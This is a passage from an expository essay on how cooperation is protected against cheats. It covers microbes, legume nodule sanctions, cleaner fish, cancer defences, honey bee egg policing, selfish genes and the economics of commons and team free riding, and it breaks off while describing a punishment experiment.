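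If cyanide isn't holding the cheats back, chance might be, as Smith and colleagues propose. When cooperators make up 99% of the cells, useful mutations unrelated to cooperation are far more likely to arise in them than in cheats, and these mutations can offset the cheats' advantage. Laboratory transfers may also help cooperation persist, because they carry some digestive enzymes into the fresh medium along with the cells. In *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2019), cultures collapsed when researchers washed those enzymes off.

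In *Sharing the sandbox*, a review of bacterial cooperation, Bruger and Waters (2015) expect policing to be uncommon among bacteria because it burdens the cells that do it and may harm their relatives. Other defences are less of a burden. *P. aeruginosa* needs molecules called rhamnolipids to swarm across a surface, and it makes them only when it has more carbon than it can use with the nitrogen available. Making them then takes almost nothing it needs, so mutants that don't make them gain no advantage. Biofilms also help by keeping enzymes close to the cells that made them.

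### What soybeans do to bacteria that stop working

Partnerships between species, called mutualisms when both sides benefit, lack one protection against cheats that microbes of a single species have. A plant and a bacterium are not relatives, so neither can spread its own genes through kin by helping the other.

Soybeans, peas and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The rhizobia "fix" nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia that the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy that the bacteria could spend on their own reproduction. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) gives two reasons why strains that fix no nitrogen might thrive. Plants pick up their rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them, so the bacteria's success doesn't depend fully on how well any one plant does.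 And several strains usually share a plant, so a non-fixing strain can live off a host that the others keep healthy.

In 2003, researchers in California and Edinburgh published a direct test of how soybean plants respond to rhizobia that cheat. They made normal rhizobia cheat by replacing the nitrogen in the air around the roots, which is usually about 80% of air, with argon, while keeping oxygen at 20%. With the little nitrogen that remained, the bacteria could fix only about 1% of their usual amount. Cheats and cooperators belonged to the same strain, so genetic differences could not explain the results. If the plants had treated all nodules alike, the bacteria in argon should have multiplied faster, since they used less energy to fix nitrogen.

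| What the researchers put in argon | Sample | Length of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All the roots of a plant | 11 pairs of plants | About three months |
| One half of a divided root system | 12 plants | About five weeks |
| A single nodule | 6 repeats | 10 days |

The bacteria in argon multiplied less in all three experiments, and their reproductive success fell by about half. Rhizobia that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sand afterwards. In two of the experiments, each plant had both working and non-working nodules, and the working ones grew heavier. This rules out the possibility, left open by the whole-plant experiment, that the plants were too starved of nitrogen to feed anything well.

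The plants seem to have reduced the bacteria's oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, the walls of the idle nodules let less oxygen through, and the oxygen level inside fell. If the plants had only sent less sugar, the bacteria would have used less oxygen and the level would have risen. The bacteria were probably not short of nitrogen themselves, because the researchers estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days.

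Kiers (2006) then set the bacteria's nitrogen fixation at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of its potential. Their reproductive success rose with the amount they fixed, so the plants' penalty for fixing less seems to be graded. The penalty was harsher when the plants also got nitrate, which made them less dependent on the bacteria.

The 2020 review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* still described it as unclear whether plants actively penalise poor nodules in natural soil, where several strains compete. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula involves repression of symbiotic functions and induction of defense* (2025) provides evidence that plants do more than withhold supplies. Nodules with non-fixing bacteria lost proteins that support the partnership, and the plant activated its defences. But plenty of nitrogen fertiliser also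 caused changes in the nodules that the study reports as signs of sanctioning. Even an effective bacterium can therefore lose its host's support because the host no longer needs it.

Pea plants penalise whole nodules rather than individual bacteria (*Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia at the level of whole nodules rather than single cells*, 2026). This works when a nodule holds the descendants of one bacterium, as it usually does. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating in Rhizobium etli-Legume Interaction* (2013), researchers gave plants a mixture of normal and non-fixing bacteria. About 40% of the nodules contained both, and inside those the non-fixers outgrew the normal bacteria. Sanctions in legumes therefore depend on assortment, because the plant can only single out cheats that live in separate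 nodules from cooperators.

### Cleaner fish and clients that can leave

Fish on coral reefs visit a small wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, which eats parasites off their skin. The wrasse prefers the fish's protective mucus, and biologists count eating it as cheating.

A client's reaction to a bite depends on how many cleaners it can reach. Visitors with access to several typically swim off, while residents with access to only one typically chase it. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (2026) models the first response. In the model, the threat of the client leaving makes the cleaner more cooperative over the course of a visit, even though eating mucus becomes more tempting as fewer parasites remain.

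*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging behavior and service quality toward client reef fish* (2025) reports that well-fed cleaners treated their clients better, although they needed them less. In tests with plastic plates that offered two foods in place of parasites and mucus, this held only when the temptation was low, and even well-fed cleaners cheated when it was high.

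Cleaners also live in male–female pairs, and males punish females that cheat. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012) considers two reasons why familiarity might matter. A male might punish his regular partner more, because he will benefit from her better behaviour later, or less, because harming her could also harm him. The finding in the title fits the second reason better.

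### Which of these responses are constraints?

Punishing a partner, choosing another and depending on a partner's success can all make cheating unprofitable, but in different ways. When a soybean cuts off a nodule's oxygen, it limits what the bacteria inside can gain, and they cannot leave. The plant effectively constrains the bacteria without an institution, since it acts only on its own partners. A resident fish that chases its cleaner does something similar but has less control over the outcome.

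A client that swims away imposes no such limit, because the cleaner loses one meal and can bite the next fish that comes along. Leaving seriously penalises the cleaner only where clients are scarce or avoid known cheats, but it does protect the client, which may be all the client needs.

The third mechanism, which biologists call partner-fidelity feedback, requires no reaction. If two partners stay together long enough, damage to one also harms the other. The clearest examples are microbes that pass from a host to its offspring, because they can reproduce only if the host does. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) note in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* that the two sides' interests coincide fully only if they always travel together and reproduce at the same time. In that case no constraint is involved, because the microbe has nothing to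 gain from exploiting its host.

Feedback of this kind can't be the full explanation, because some partnerships are stable even though the young get their microbes from the surroundings. Sørensen and colleagues list several, including legumes, deep-sea tube worms and the bobtail squid with its luminous bacteria.

### How serious a threat is cheating?

Christian and Bever (2018), in *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, write that cheats and cooperators have coexisted over long spans of evolutionary time, and that cheating seems to pose little threat to most mutualisms. They contrast this with the theoretical prediction that any partnership without safeguards should collapse.

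Part of the disagreement is about whether poor partners count as cheats. Rhizobia that fix little nitrogen are common in some soils, but the soybean rhizobia in argon gained nothing by giving less. The non-fixers in mixed nodules are genuine cheats, though, and Christian and Bever cite other rhizobia whose less helpful strains were fitter.

Cheats that flourish in the laboratory may be rare in the wild. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that every one made invertase. Biologists had taken variation in the number of invertase genes as a sign of wild cheats, but the only variants in this sample were three strains from sugary nectar, which had extra copies of the gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences in the local supply of sucrose could explain such variation without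 any cheating. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, argues that whether *Myxococcus* cells gain by cheating depends on their surroundings and on how the benefits add up, so biologists shouldn't assume that every shared product creates a prisoner's dilemma.

However, a shortage of cheats does not show that safeguards are unnecessary, because effective safeguards would also make cheats scarce. A better test is to remove the safeguard and see whether cheats spread. Washing the enzymes out of *Pseudomonas* cultures came close to this, and those cultures collapsed. The soybean experiments show that a safeguard exists and has an effect, but they included no plants that were unable to apply it, so they do not show how quickly the partnership would fail without it.

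Christian and Bever offer a reason why cheats might survive even against a discriminating host. A plant has to spend carbon on building a home for its microbes before it can tell which ones are any good. Cheats and helpers share this start-up carbon equally. Afterwards the plant withholds a fraction f of its further carbon from the cheats. Both types grow faster with more carbon, up to a maximum birth rate b, and die at rate d. Helping lowers the helpers' birth rate by a fraction s. Helpers can persist only if

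f > b × s / (b − d).

Suppose b is 1, d is 0.2 and s is 0.2. A cheat can then survive on three quarters of the carbon that a helper needs. With no start-up carbon, the plant must withhold more than a quarter of its carbon from the cheats for the helpers to win. If half of the carbon is start-up carbon, the plant must withhold more than half of the rest. If more than three quarters is start-up carbon, the cheats win even if the plant discriminates perfectly.

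The two types can coexist between these extremes. Cheats mainly use up the start-up carbon, so when they are common, most of what remains is carbon that the plant reserves for helpers. In this model, the plant has to supply start-up carbon to find out which partners help, and some of it feeds cheats, so their presence doesn't mean that the partnership is failing.

### When parasites or cheats help a partnership

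Other species can also change how much a partner gains by cheating. Some ants grow a fungus for food, and each new queen carries a piece of it to her new nest. Parasitic moulds of the genus *Escovopsis* attack the gardens. Little and Currie (2009), in *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships*, tested whether the parasite makes cheating more harmful to the cheat. To imitate cheating ants, they replaced two of the four female workers in small colonies with males, which eat the fungus but don't tend it. To imitate a cheating fungus, they took gardens from another ant species and removed by hand the nutritious swellings that feed the ants. They then infected some of the gardens with the mould.

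Three days later, the gardens with both a cheat and an infection had lost significantly more fungus than those with only one. Both partners live off the garden, so cheating harms both of them more when the parasite is present. The researchers imposed the cheating themselves, so although the experiment shows the harm it does during an infection, it doesn't show that cheats would otherwise have spread.

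Little and Currie also simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which parasites spoil some encounters. In those encounters, anyone who cheats or meets a cheat loses the benefit. Starting from equal numbers of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, the cooperators won if parasites affected at least 51% of the population. Parasites therefore have to be very common to protect players who never retaliate. A short calculation gives almost the same threshold if the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and a spoiled encounter gives each player 2 if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. If parasites spoil a fraction q of encounters, cooperators average 0.5 + 0.5q and defectors 1.5 − 1.5q, so cooperators lead once q passes one half.

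Cheating can sometimes keep a community together. Duchenne, Aubert and colleagues (2023), in *When cheating turns into a stabilizing mechanism of plant–pollinator communities*, studied birds that pierce flowers and drink the nectar without pollinating them. They call this conservative cheating if the bird could have pollinated the flower, and innovative cheating if it could not, for instance because the flower is much longer than its bill. Innovative cheating gives a specialised bird extra food, and if that keeps the bird alive, it goes on pollinating the flowers that suit it.

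In a model with 20 plant species and 20 pollinators, conservative cheating almost always reduced the number of species that survived. Innovative cheating could increase it, but by 4.7% at most, and mainly when the cheats were specialists, cheated in moderation and belonged to a partnership that required little investment. The benefit tended to disappear in communities half the size. In about 34,000 observed visits to flowers in Costa Rica and Ecuador, the robbers tended to be specialists and mostly robbed flowers that they couldn't pollinate, which fits the favourable pattern in the model. The model doesn't include evolution, so it doesn't show whether robbery would stay moderate over many generations.

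### Enforcement by the partner that controls the supply

Soybeans show that enforcement can work with no authority above the two partners, partly because the enforcer benefits. A plant that stops supporting an idle nodule can put those resources into a working one, so it has no reason to leave enforcement to other plants. This avoids second-order free riding, a problem for punishment in groups. Bruger and Waters likewise expect sanctions to evolve more readily between partners than policing does within a bacterial population, because an unproductive partner is a direct loss.

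The other reason is that a plant has more power over its partner than a client fish does. The plant controls the oxygen and carbon, and the bacteria in a nodule can't leave. A client fish can only choose whether to stay. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by the biologist Steven Frank in which well-supplied individuals invest heavily in policing and poorly supplied ones don't invest at all. This may explain why soybeans given extra nitrate policed their bacteria more harshly.

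A partner with that much control can also use it to exploit the other. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* keeps green algae inside its body and takes more than half of the carbon they fix. It adjusts their number to get the most carbon for the least nitrogen, and it can digest them. The algae grow faster on their own at every light level tested. Corals take about 95% of what their algae produce and keep them short of nitrogen. Those algae take about 3 days to double when they live free, but 70 to 100 days inside a coral.

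## How do bodies and insect colonies restrain their own members?

Animal bodies and insect colonies face a problem similar to that of a soybean plant restraining unrelated bacteria, but among relatives. Most of a body's cells leave no descendants outside it, and most honey bee workers leave no offspring. Eggs and sperm reproduce for the whole body, and queens for the whole colony. A cell or worker that starts reproducing for itself uses up shared resources and stops doing its share of the work.

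### Cancer as cheating among cells

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of the cooperation that makes a body possible. Cooperating cells limit their own division, die when they are damaged or surplus, do specialised jobs, share oxygen and nutrients, and maintain the material around them. Cancer cells can fail at all five by multiplying unchecked, surviving damage that should kill them, losing their specialised form, drawing new blood vessels towards themselves and breaking down the surrounding tissue. This gives them an advantage inside the body, because a cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more copies of itself.

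By adulthood, a person's cells have copied their DNA about 30 trillion times (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016, *How elephants beat cancer*), and any of those copies could contain a mutation that leads to cancer.

The body's first defence is to control cell division. Apart from stem cells, their immediate descendants and a few tissues such as the liver, adult cells rarely divide. Several overlapping checks restrain them, so one check can fail without leaving the cell free to divide.

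A cell that gets past these checks, or whose DNA is badly damaged, may destroy itself. Biologists call this programmed cell death, or apoptosis, and in humans it depends heavily on a gene called TP53. People normally have two working copies. Those with one defective copy have about a 90% lifetime chance of developing cancer, according to the review *Peto's Paradox*.

The structure of tissues also helps restrain cancer. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* notes that many mutations that push blood stem cells towards cancer also make them more likely to turn into cells that don't divide, so healthy stem cells take their place. Some tissues physically squeeze out clumps of cancerous cells. The immune system destroys others, but it can fail. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial tumour that spreads from animal to animal, apparently because their immune genes vary so little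 that their bodies don't reject one another's cells.

Finally, most animals start life as a single cell, so all the cells in a new body carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but it still helps to pass on its genes through the body's eggs or sperm. Because the new body grows from one cell, it also doesn't inherit any cheating cells that arose elsewhere in the parent's body.

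Deterrence would do little against cancer. Except for rare contagious cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, each cancer arises separately in one body and dies with it, so penalties can't make cancer cells rarer in the next generation. The body has to stop each cancer as it arises. These defences can improve over generations because the genes for them are inherited.

### Why elephants don't get more cancer

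If every cell carried the same risk, large animals would almost all get cancer. Suppose a small animal has a 3% lifetime chance of cancer. An animal with a hundred times as many cells would have a chance of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. For its chance to stay at 3%, its risk per cell would have to be about a hundredth of the small animal's.

Yet cancer rates don't rise with body size across species, a mismatch known as Peto's paradox. The likely explanation is that large, long-lived animals have evolved stronger defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of the TP53 gene and humans have one (or 40 and 2, counting the copies from both parents). Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that the number of copies grew along with body size in the elephant lineage, and that the extra copies make elephant cells more likely to destroy themselves after DNA damage. The timing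 alone doesn't prove that the copies protect against cancer, but *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* reports that mice engineered to carry extra copies resist it.

Tumour counts provide only weak evidence that elephants have unusually strong defences against cancer. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* cites a study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants. Aktipis and colleagues report more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations of various animals, in which 2.8% of the mammals had cancer. At that rate, a sample of 35 would contain no cancers 37% of the time. The evidence for naked mole rats is stronger, because more than 380 post-mortems found no malignant tumours, when the mammal average would predict about 11. But naked mole rats are small, so large body size can't be the only reason that strong defences evolve.

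The elephants' defences against tumours are also incomplete. Asian elephants develop both benign and malignant tumours more often than African savanna elephants, according to *Aging: What We Can Learn From Elephants*.

### How honey bees police one another's eggs

Honey bee workers can't mate, but they can have sons, because they have ovaries and unfertilised bee eggs develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her sons (a relatedness of 0.5) than to her brothers, the queen's sons (0.25), which gives her a reason to lay.

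Her interest in other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

0.125 + 0.25/n.

A worker's relatedness to her brothers is 0.25. If the queen has mated with only one male, the worker's relatedness to her nephews, the sons of other workers, is 0.375, so she does better to raise nephews than brothers. If the queen has mated with more than two males, relatedness to nephews falls below 0.25 on average, and a worker gains by destroying another worker's male egg if a brother is raised in its place. Honey bee queens mate with ten or more males, so each worker should benefit from laying eggs herself and stopping other workers from laying.

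Ratnieks and Visscher tested this prediction in 1989. Ratnieks describes the method in his lecture slides, *Male Production*. The researchers used forceps to move worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies and queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen into neighbouring cells of a comb. They then put the comb into a test hive, behind a grid that kept the hive's queen away. All 15 test colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs.

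The Wire Science's *Strife in the Harmonious World of Honey Bees* gives the survival rates after 24 hours:

| Source of the eggs | Worker-laid eggs left | Queen-laid eggs left |
|---|---|---|
| The test colony itself | 2% | 61% |
| A different colony | Under 1% | 59% |

None of the eggs in the second row came from the workers' relatives, so workers cannot be deciding which eggs to spare by recognising kin. Queens mark their eggs chemically, and workers destroy eggs that lack the mark. Of all the restraints in bodies and colonies, this one is most like an institution, because many individuals apply the same rule to every egg.

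Most of the loss of about 40% of the queen's eggs seems to come from the handling. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) left queen-laid eggs where they were and found that workers wrongly removed only 9.6% of those in drone cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells over two days. The queen soon replaced most of the removed eggs, so the colony loses little to policing mistakes.

### Does policing make workers cooperate?

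Destroying eggs limits what a cheat can gain, but the colony still loses her labour if she spends her time laying. It does better if policing also discourages workers from trying. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how many workers should lay if nobody policed them. They assumed that a laying worker does no other work. Each additional layer then makes the colony less productive and faces more competition from other layers, so at some point laying no longer pays. In a large colony, the balance comes when the share of workers that lay is

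(1 − r) / (1 + r),

where r is the average relatedness among workers.

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Predicted share that lay without policing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

In honey bee colonies with a queen, only 0.01–0.1% of workers lay eggs. When the queen dies, policing stops and about 40% lay, not far from the predicted 54%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policing, because a colony without a queen has no brothers left to raise and will soon die, so its workers also have less reason to keep working.

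*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honey bee with nine species of wasp. The more reliably a species destroyed worker-laid eggs, the smaller the share of its workers that laid any. Causation could partly run the other way, because workers may destroy a larger share of these eggs when there are fewer to find. But the data on relatedness support the paper's interpretation that policing deters workers from laying. In colonies without a queen, and so without policing, closer relatedness went with fewer laying workers, as kinship theory predicts, but in colonies with a queen it went with more. Close relatives gain less by policing one another, and the weaker policing seems to affect laying more than the closer relatedness does.

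Honey bee workers cheat more than early work suggested. The Wire Science reports that an early study found that 0.12% of males were workers' sons. A larger study using genetic markers found 4.2%, rising to 6.2% in the swarming season, when males have the best chance of mating. A few paternal lines in each colony did much of the cheating. Policing can also lapse. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports that queenless groups of ants let only 4% of worker-laid eggs survive at first, but 77% after living with such eggs for nine weeks.

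Honey bees also control which larvae become queens, and here they rely on prevention. Workers raise future queens in special large cells and give all other female larvae too little food to become queens, so only about 0.01% of females do. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells, so the workers can't ration the food. Up to 20% of females become queens, which is what Ratnieks and Wenseleers predict if larvae choose for themselves. Surplus queens keep developing even though workers kill them almost at once. The killing doesn't remove the incentive to become a queen, because the colony still needs a new one occasionally and only a larva that has developed into a queen can fill that role.

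### Genes that spread at the body's expense

The same conflict occurs inside the genome. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm. A selfish genetic element is a piece of DNA that gets passed on more often than that, often while harming its carrier. Transposons, for example, copy themselves into new places in the genome, and they make up about half of human DNA. Harmful elements can spread because mating carries them into new family lines. Without sex (or some other way of moving between family lines), an element that harmed its carriers would decline with them.

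A gene does better in a healthy carrier, so a mutation that silences a harmful transposon can spread quickly through a population. Biologists first detected one such transposon, the P element, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, because it damaged the offspring of mothers that lacked it. American populations evolved a way to silence it with small RNA molecules in under 40 years. The P element has since entered a second species of fruit fly, and several strains of that species can already silence it.

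Suppression also works against *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live in insect cells and pass from mother to offspring. Sons don't pass them on, and in the great eggfly butterfly the bacteria can kill so many male eggs that only a few percent of adults are male. A butterfly gene that keeps infected males alive can spread through a population within a few generations.

Conflict within an organism is hard to see when it is successfully suppressed. Mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, have their own genes and pass only through the mother, so they gain nothing from pollen. Some of these genes make plants male-sterile, but biologists rarely find such plants in the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*. The sterility appears when they cross it with a related species, which separates the mitochondrial genes from the nuclear genes that suppress them.

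People who try to design selfish elements run into the same defences. Engineers hope to use "gene drives" to spread useful traits, such as a reduced ability to carry malaria, through wild mosquitoes. One of their main worries is that the mosquitoes will evolve suppressors. This is less likely when the drive does its carriers little harm, because stopping it then brings little benefit.

### Tying each member's success to the group's

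The biologist Steven Frank drew a general theory from cases like these. If members of a group cannot gain at one another's expense, each can do better only if the group does. Repressing competition within the group can therefore support cooperation even among unrelated members.

A small model shows the effect. Each of n unrelated members divides its effort between producing for the group and grabbing from what the group has produced. A fraction a of the output goes to everyone equally, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how much they grab. At the Nash equilibrium, the group's output, as a fraction of the maximum, is

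1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − a)).

A group of four with none of its output protected produces 25% of what it could. Protecting 90% of the output raises this to 77%, and protecting 99% raises it to 97%. A group of forty with 90% protected produces only 20% of what it could, so larger groups need more complete protection.

The model assumes that members put any effort they don't spend on producing into grabbing a larger share. In the public goods game, the project pays everyone equally, but players still free ride because they can keep their tokens. Equal shares aren't enough if members can gain more by using their effort outside the group. A bee whose eggs won't survive has few alternatives to working for the colony.

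The model also leaves out who does the repressing and what they lose by doing it. Frank's own model of mutual policing drew a related criticism, that its assumptions made policing especially likely to evolve.

Ågren, Davies and Foster took up the question in their 2019 review. They define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least in part, because it reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. An individual that deals with several partners experiences a level of selfishness

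y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …,

where z is how selfish each partner is and β is how much the individual deals with that partner. Enforcement lowers y. Suppose that an individual deals equally with one fully selfish partner (z = 1) and one fully cooperative one (z = 0), so y is 0.5. It can shift its dealings until the selfish partner accounts for only a tenth of them, which lowers y to 0.1. Or it can keep dealing equally with both and make the selfish partner half as selfish, which lowers y to 0.25.

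The review collects examples from every level of life and models systems as different as early replicating molecules and flowers with their pollinators. In every model, selfishness evolved when there was no enforcement, and enforcement evolved under some conditions, though it was rarer or less effective when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. The review concludes that enforcement is central to cooperation because it can sustain cooperation in more cases than relatedness or shared inheritance can.

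Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can be widespread without being very important in every case. How widespread it is also depends on their definition, which includes choosing a better partner and even a damaged cell's self-destruction. Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, objected that this definition lumps together helping and harming. Ågren and colleagues replied that a host can favour good microbes by feeding them or by poisoning their rivals, with the same effect on how the microbes evolve.

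### Stewart's managers

John Stewart, a theorist at the Free University of Brussels, argues in *The Self-Organizing Society* (2017) that complex cooperation at any level, from molecules to nations, needs a "manager", a system of constraints that can itself evolve. A manager suppresses free riders and supports members whose work benefits the group but brings them no return. It can stand outside the members, like a government, or exist as a copy inside each of them, like the genes in a body's cells or the norms of a tribe. If it works well, members serve the group even when they pursue only their own interests.

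*Self-Organization and The Origins of Life* (2017) applies the idea to the first cells. Networks of chemicals that help to produce one another could have formed without genes, but side reactions would have drained them, and they would have lost useful molecules that nothing in the network helped to produce. Stewart proposes that life began when RNA took over such networks and managed them. These events left little direct evidence, and the paper discusses how researchers might test the hypothesis.

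The weakest step in Stewart's argument is his claim that a manager that lives off the group's output will want the group to thrive. Suppose that members produce 100 units when the manager takes nothing, and one unit less for every percentage point that it takes. The manager then does best by taking half, which cuts output to 50. A manager copied into every member avoids this problem because it has no separate income. That works for the cells of a body because they share their genes, so the most convincing example of a manager is also a case of very high relatedness. Stewart concedes that modern governments often serve interests other than those of society as a whole.

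### Would these groups fail without enforcement?

Before policing appeared, relatedness did much to restrain selfish behaviour. Complex bodies that can't revert to single-celled life have evolved only where groups of cells grow from a single cell, and distinct worker castes seem to have evolved only in insects whose queens mated with a single male. Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that coercion helped insect societies to get started. They calculate that without policing, 46% of honey bee workers would refrain from laying eggs, compared with 86% of workers in a species whose queens mate once. Policing often depends on kinship too, because a worker who polices others benefits genetically through her brothers.

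Some groups also survive with weak enforcement. *Melipona* colonies survive despite wasting up to a fifth of their female larvae. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* survives even though it seems to have lost effective control of some of its transposons, which now take up more DNA than the entire genome of some related species. But some lineages of honey bee workers, including parasitic Cape bees in South Africa, lay eggs that escape policing, and these workers can destroy whole colonies and devastate apiaries.

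Biologists can study only the groups that lasted. The review found enforcement in nearly all of them, which is what we would expect if groups without it usually died out. But we would expect the same if enforcement merely made successful groups a little more productive, or if it evolved after cooperation was already secure. The review also notes that it could count only cases where somebody had looked for enforcement. Experiments don't always show whether groups need enforcement, either. When researchers prevented superb fairy-wrens from helping at the nest, the breeding males punished those birds. Like the soybean experiments, this shows that enforcement exists, but not that the group would fail without it.

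Some writers nevertheless treat the biology as a guide to policy. In *The Other Invisible Hand*, Bhalla calls for economic policies that mimic tumour-suppressor genes. The analogy leaves out why those genes could evolve. They can make a cell destroy itself, but the cell loses nothing in evolutionary terms if its identical relatives live on. A firm or a person has no such relatives to benefit from the sacrifice.

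## What has kept people from overusing what they share?

People have managed some shared forests, pastures and canals for centuries, although many economists have concluded that only a government or a private owner could stop users from ruining what they share. Since the 1950s economists have explained why fishing crews, for example, would be expected to ruin their fishery. Kinship also gives crews little reason to limit their catch, because those who share a stock are rarely close relatives.

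### Why an open fishery makes no money

The economist H. Scott Gordon argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) that overfishing happens because fisheries yield no economic rent. Rent is what a resource earns beyond the cost of using it, and that cost includes what the crews could have earned elsewhere. A farm owner collects the rent and so turns away workers who would add less than they cost. Nobody owns the open sea, so new boats keep arriving as long as they can cover their costs.

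Suppose each boat costs $20,000 a year to run and lands fish worth $60,000 minus $1,000 for every boat in the fleet.

| Boats | Each boat's catch | Total catch | Fleet's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $40,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 | $30,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| 40 | $20,000 | $800,000 | $0 |

The fleet makes the most money with 20 boats. A 21st boat makes a profit of $19,000 but costs the others $1,000 each, or $20,000 in total. Each new owner ignores the loss to the others, so boats keep joining until there are 40, which together land no more fish than 20 did.

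The better-known version of the argument is Hardin's (1968) pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that economists usually credit the theory to Gordon and to Anthony Scott, neither of whom Hardin mentions. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that society responds by prohibiting robbery rather than appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility. Hardin was writing mainly about population growth, where he thought appeals to conscience would be self-defeating because people who heeded them would have fewer children than people who didn't.

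Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin for favouring coercive regulation and prefers the older literature on property rights, including Gordon's paper. The two remedies overlap, though, because property rights also need enforcement. A right to part of a fishery is worth little unless somebody keeps everyone else from taking the fish.

### Why a team that shares everything will shirk

Free riding also affects groups that produce something together. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) recounts the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that free riding threatens any group organised to pursue a collective end. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that a team can't fix free riding just by changing how it divides its earnings.

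Suppose a team can observe only its total output and divides all of it among its members. Suppose also that everyone works efficiently, meaning that each member's last $1 of output takes about $1 worth of effort. A member who slacks off just enough to reduce output by $1 then saves about $1 worth of effort, so the sharing rule must cut that member's pay by at least $1 to discourage it. But nobody knows who slacked off, so the rule must cut everybody's pay by $1. A team of four would have to pay out $4 less when output has fallen by only $1, which is impossible if it shares out everything.

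In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border calls the usual textbook argument, which uses calculus, a "fake proof" because it covers only sharing rules without sudden jumps. He then gives a proof that covers the rest.

Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who takes the money if the team misses its target. Four members might agree to receive $250 each if output reaches $1,000, and to hand everything to the outsider if it falls short. Each member then loses $250 by shirking. But the outsider profits when the team fails, and might pay a member to shirk. And if each member expects the others to shirk, nobody has a reason to work. Rasmusen (1987) found another solution for teams whose members dislike risk. If output falls short, the team fines one member chosen at random and gives the money to the others. This keeps the money in the team but still penalises every member, because they all dislike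 the gamble.

The theorem applies where nobody can tell who shirked. If members can see what each person did, they can penalise whoever shirked. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people will do so.

### Why contributions fall

When players in a public goods game can't punish free riders, their contributions usually fall to almost nothing by the end. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments, in which players began by contributing an average of 40–60% of their tokens. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

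One explanation is that players gradually learn that free riding earns them more. But when the economist James Andreoni unexpectedly restarted the game, contributions recovered, which shouldn't have happened if players had simply learned to free ride.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, looked for the cause by measuring how much people wanted to contribute. They asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three members of their group. The answers could affect the students' earnings, so the students had a reason to be honest. In a separate part of the experiment, the same students played ten ordinary rounds and guessed in each round what the others would give.

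Only 23% of players were free riders, who gave nothing no matter what the others did. Another 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more. But many of these wanted to give a little less than the others, and Fischbacher and Gächter found that this was enough to bring contributions down. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 1.3 by the tenth round. Real players also lowered their expectations, but more slowly.

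Free riders speed up the decline, but in the researchers' simulations contributions also fell without them. So a group can lose nearly all its cooperation even when most of its members are willing to cooperate, and excluding the purely selfish members wouldn't be enough to prevent the decline.

### When players can punish one another

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Taking away 10% of a player's earnings for the round cost the punisher 1 token, taking half cost 9, and taking everything cost 30. Nobody received the lost tokens, so these groups no longer kept everything they produced.

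The 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. Some stayed with the same three partners, while the others changed groups every round. Nobody could build a reputation, because the screen listed the other players anonymously and in a new order each time.

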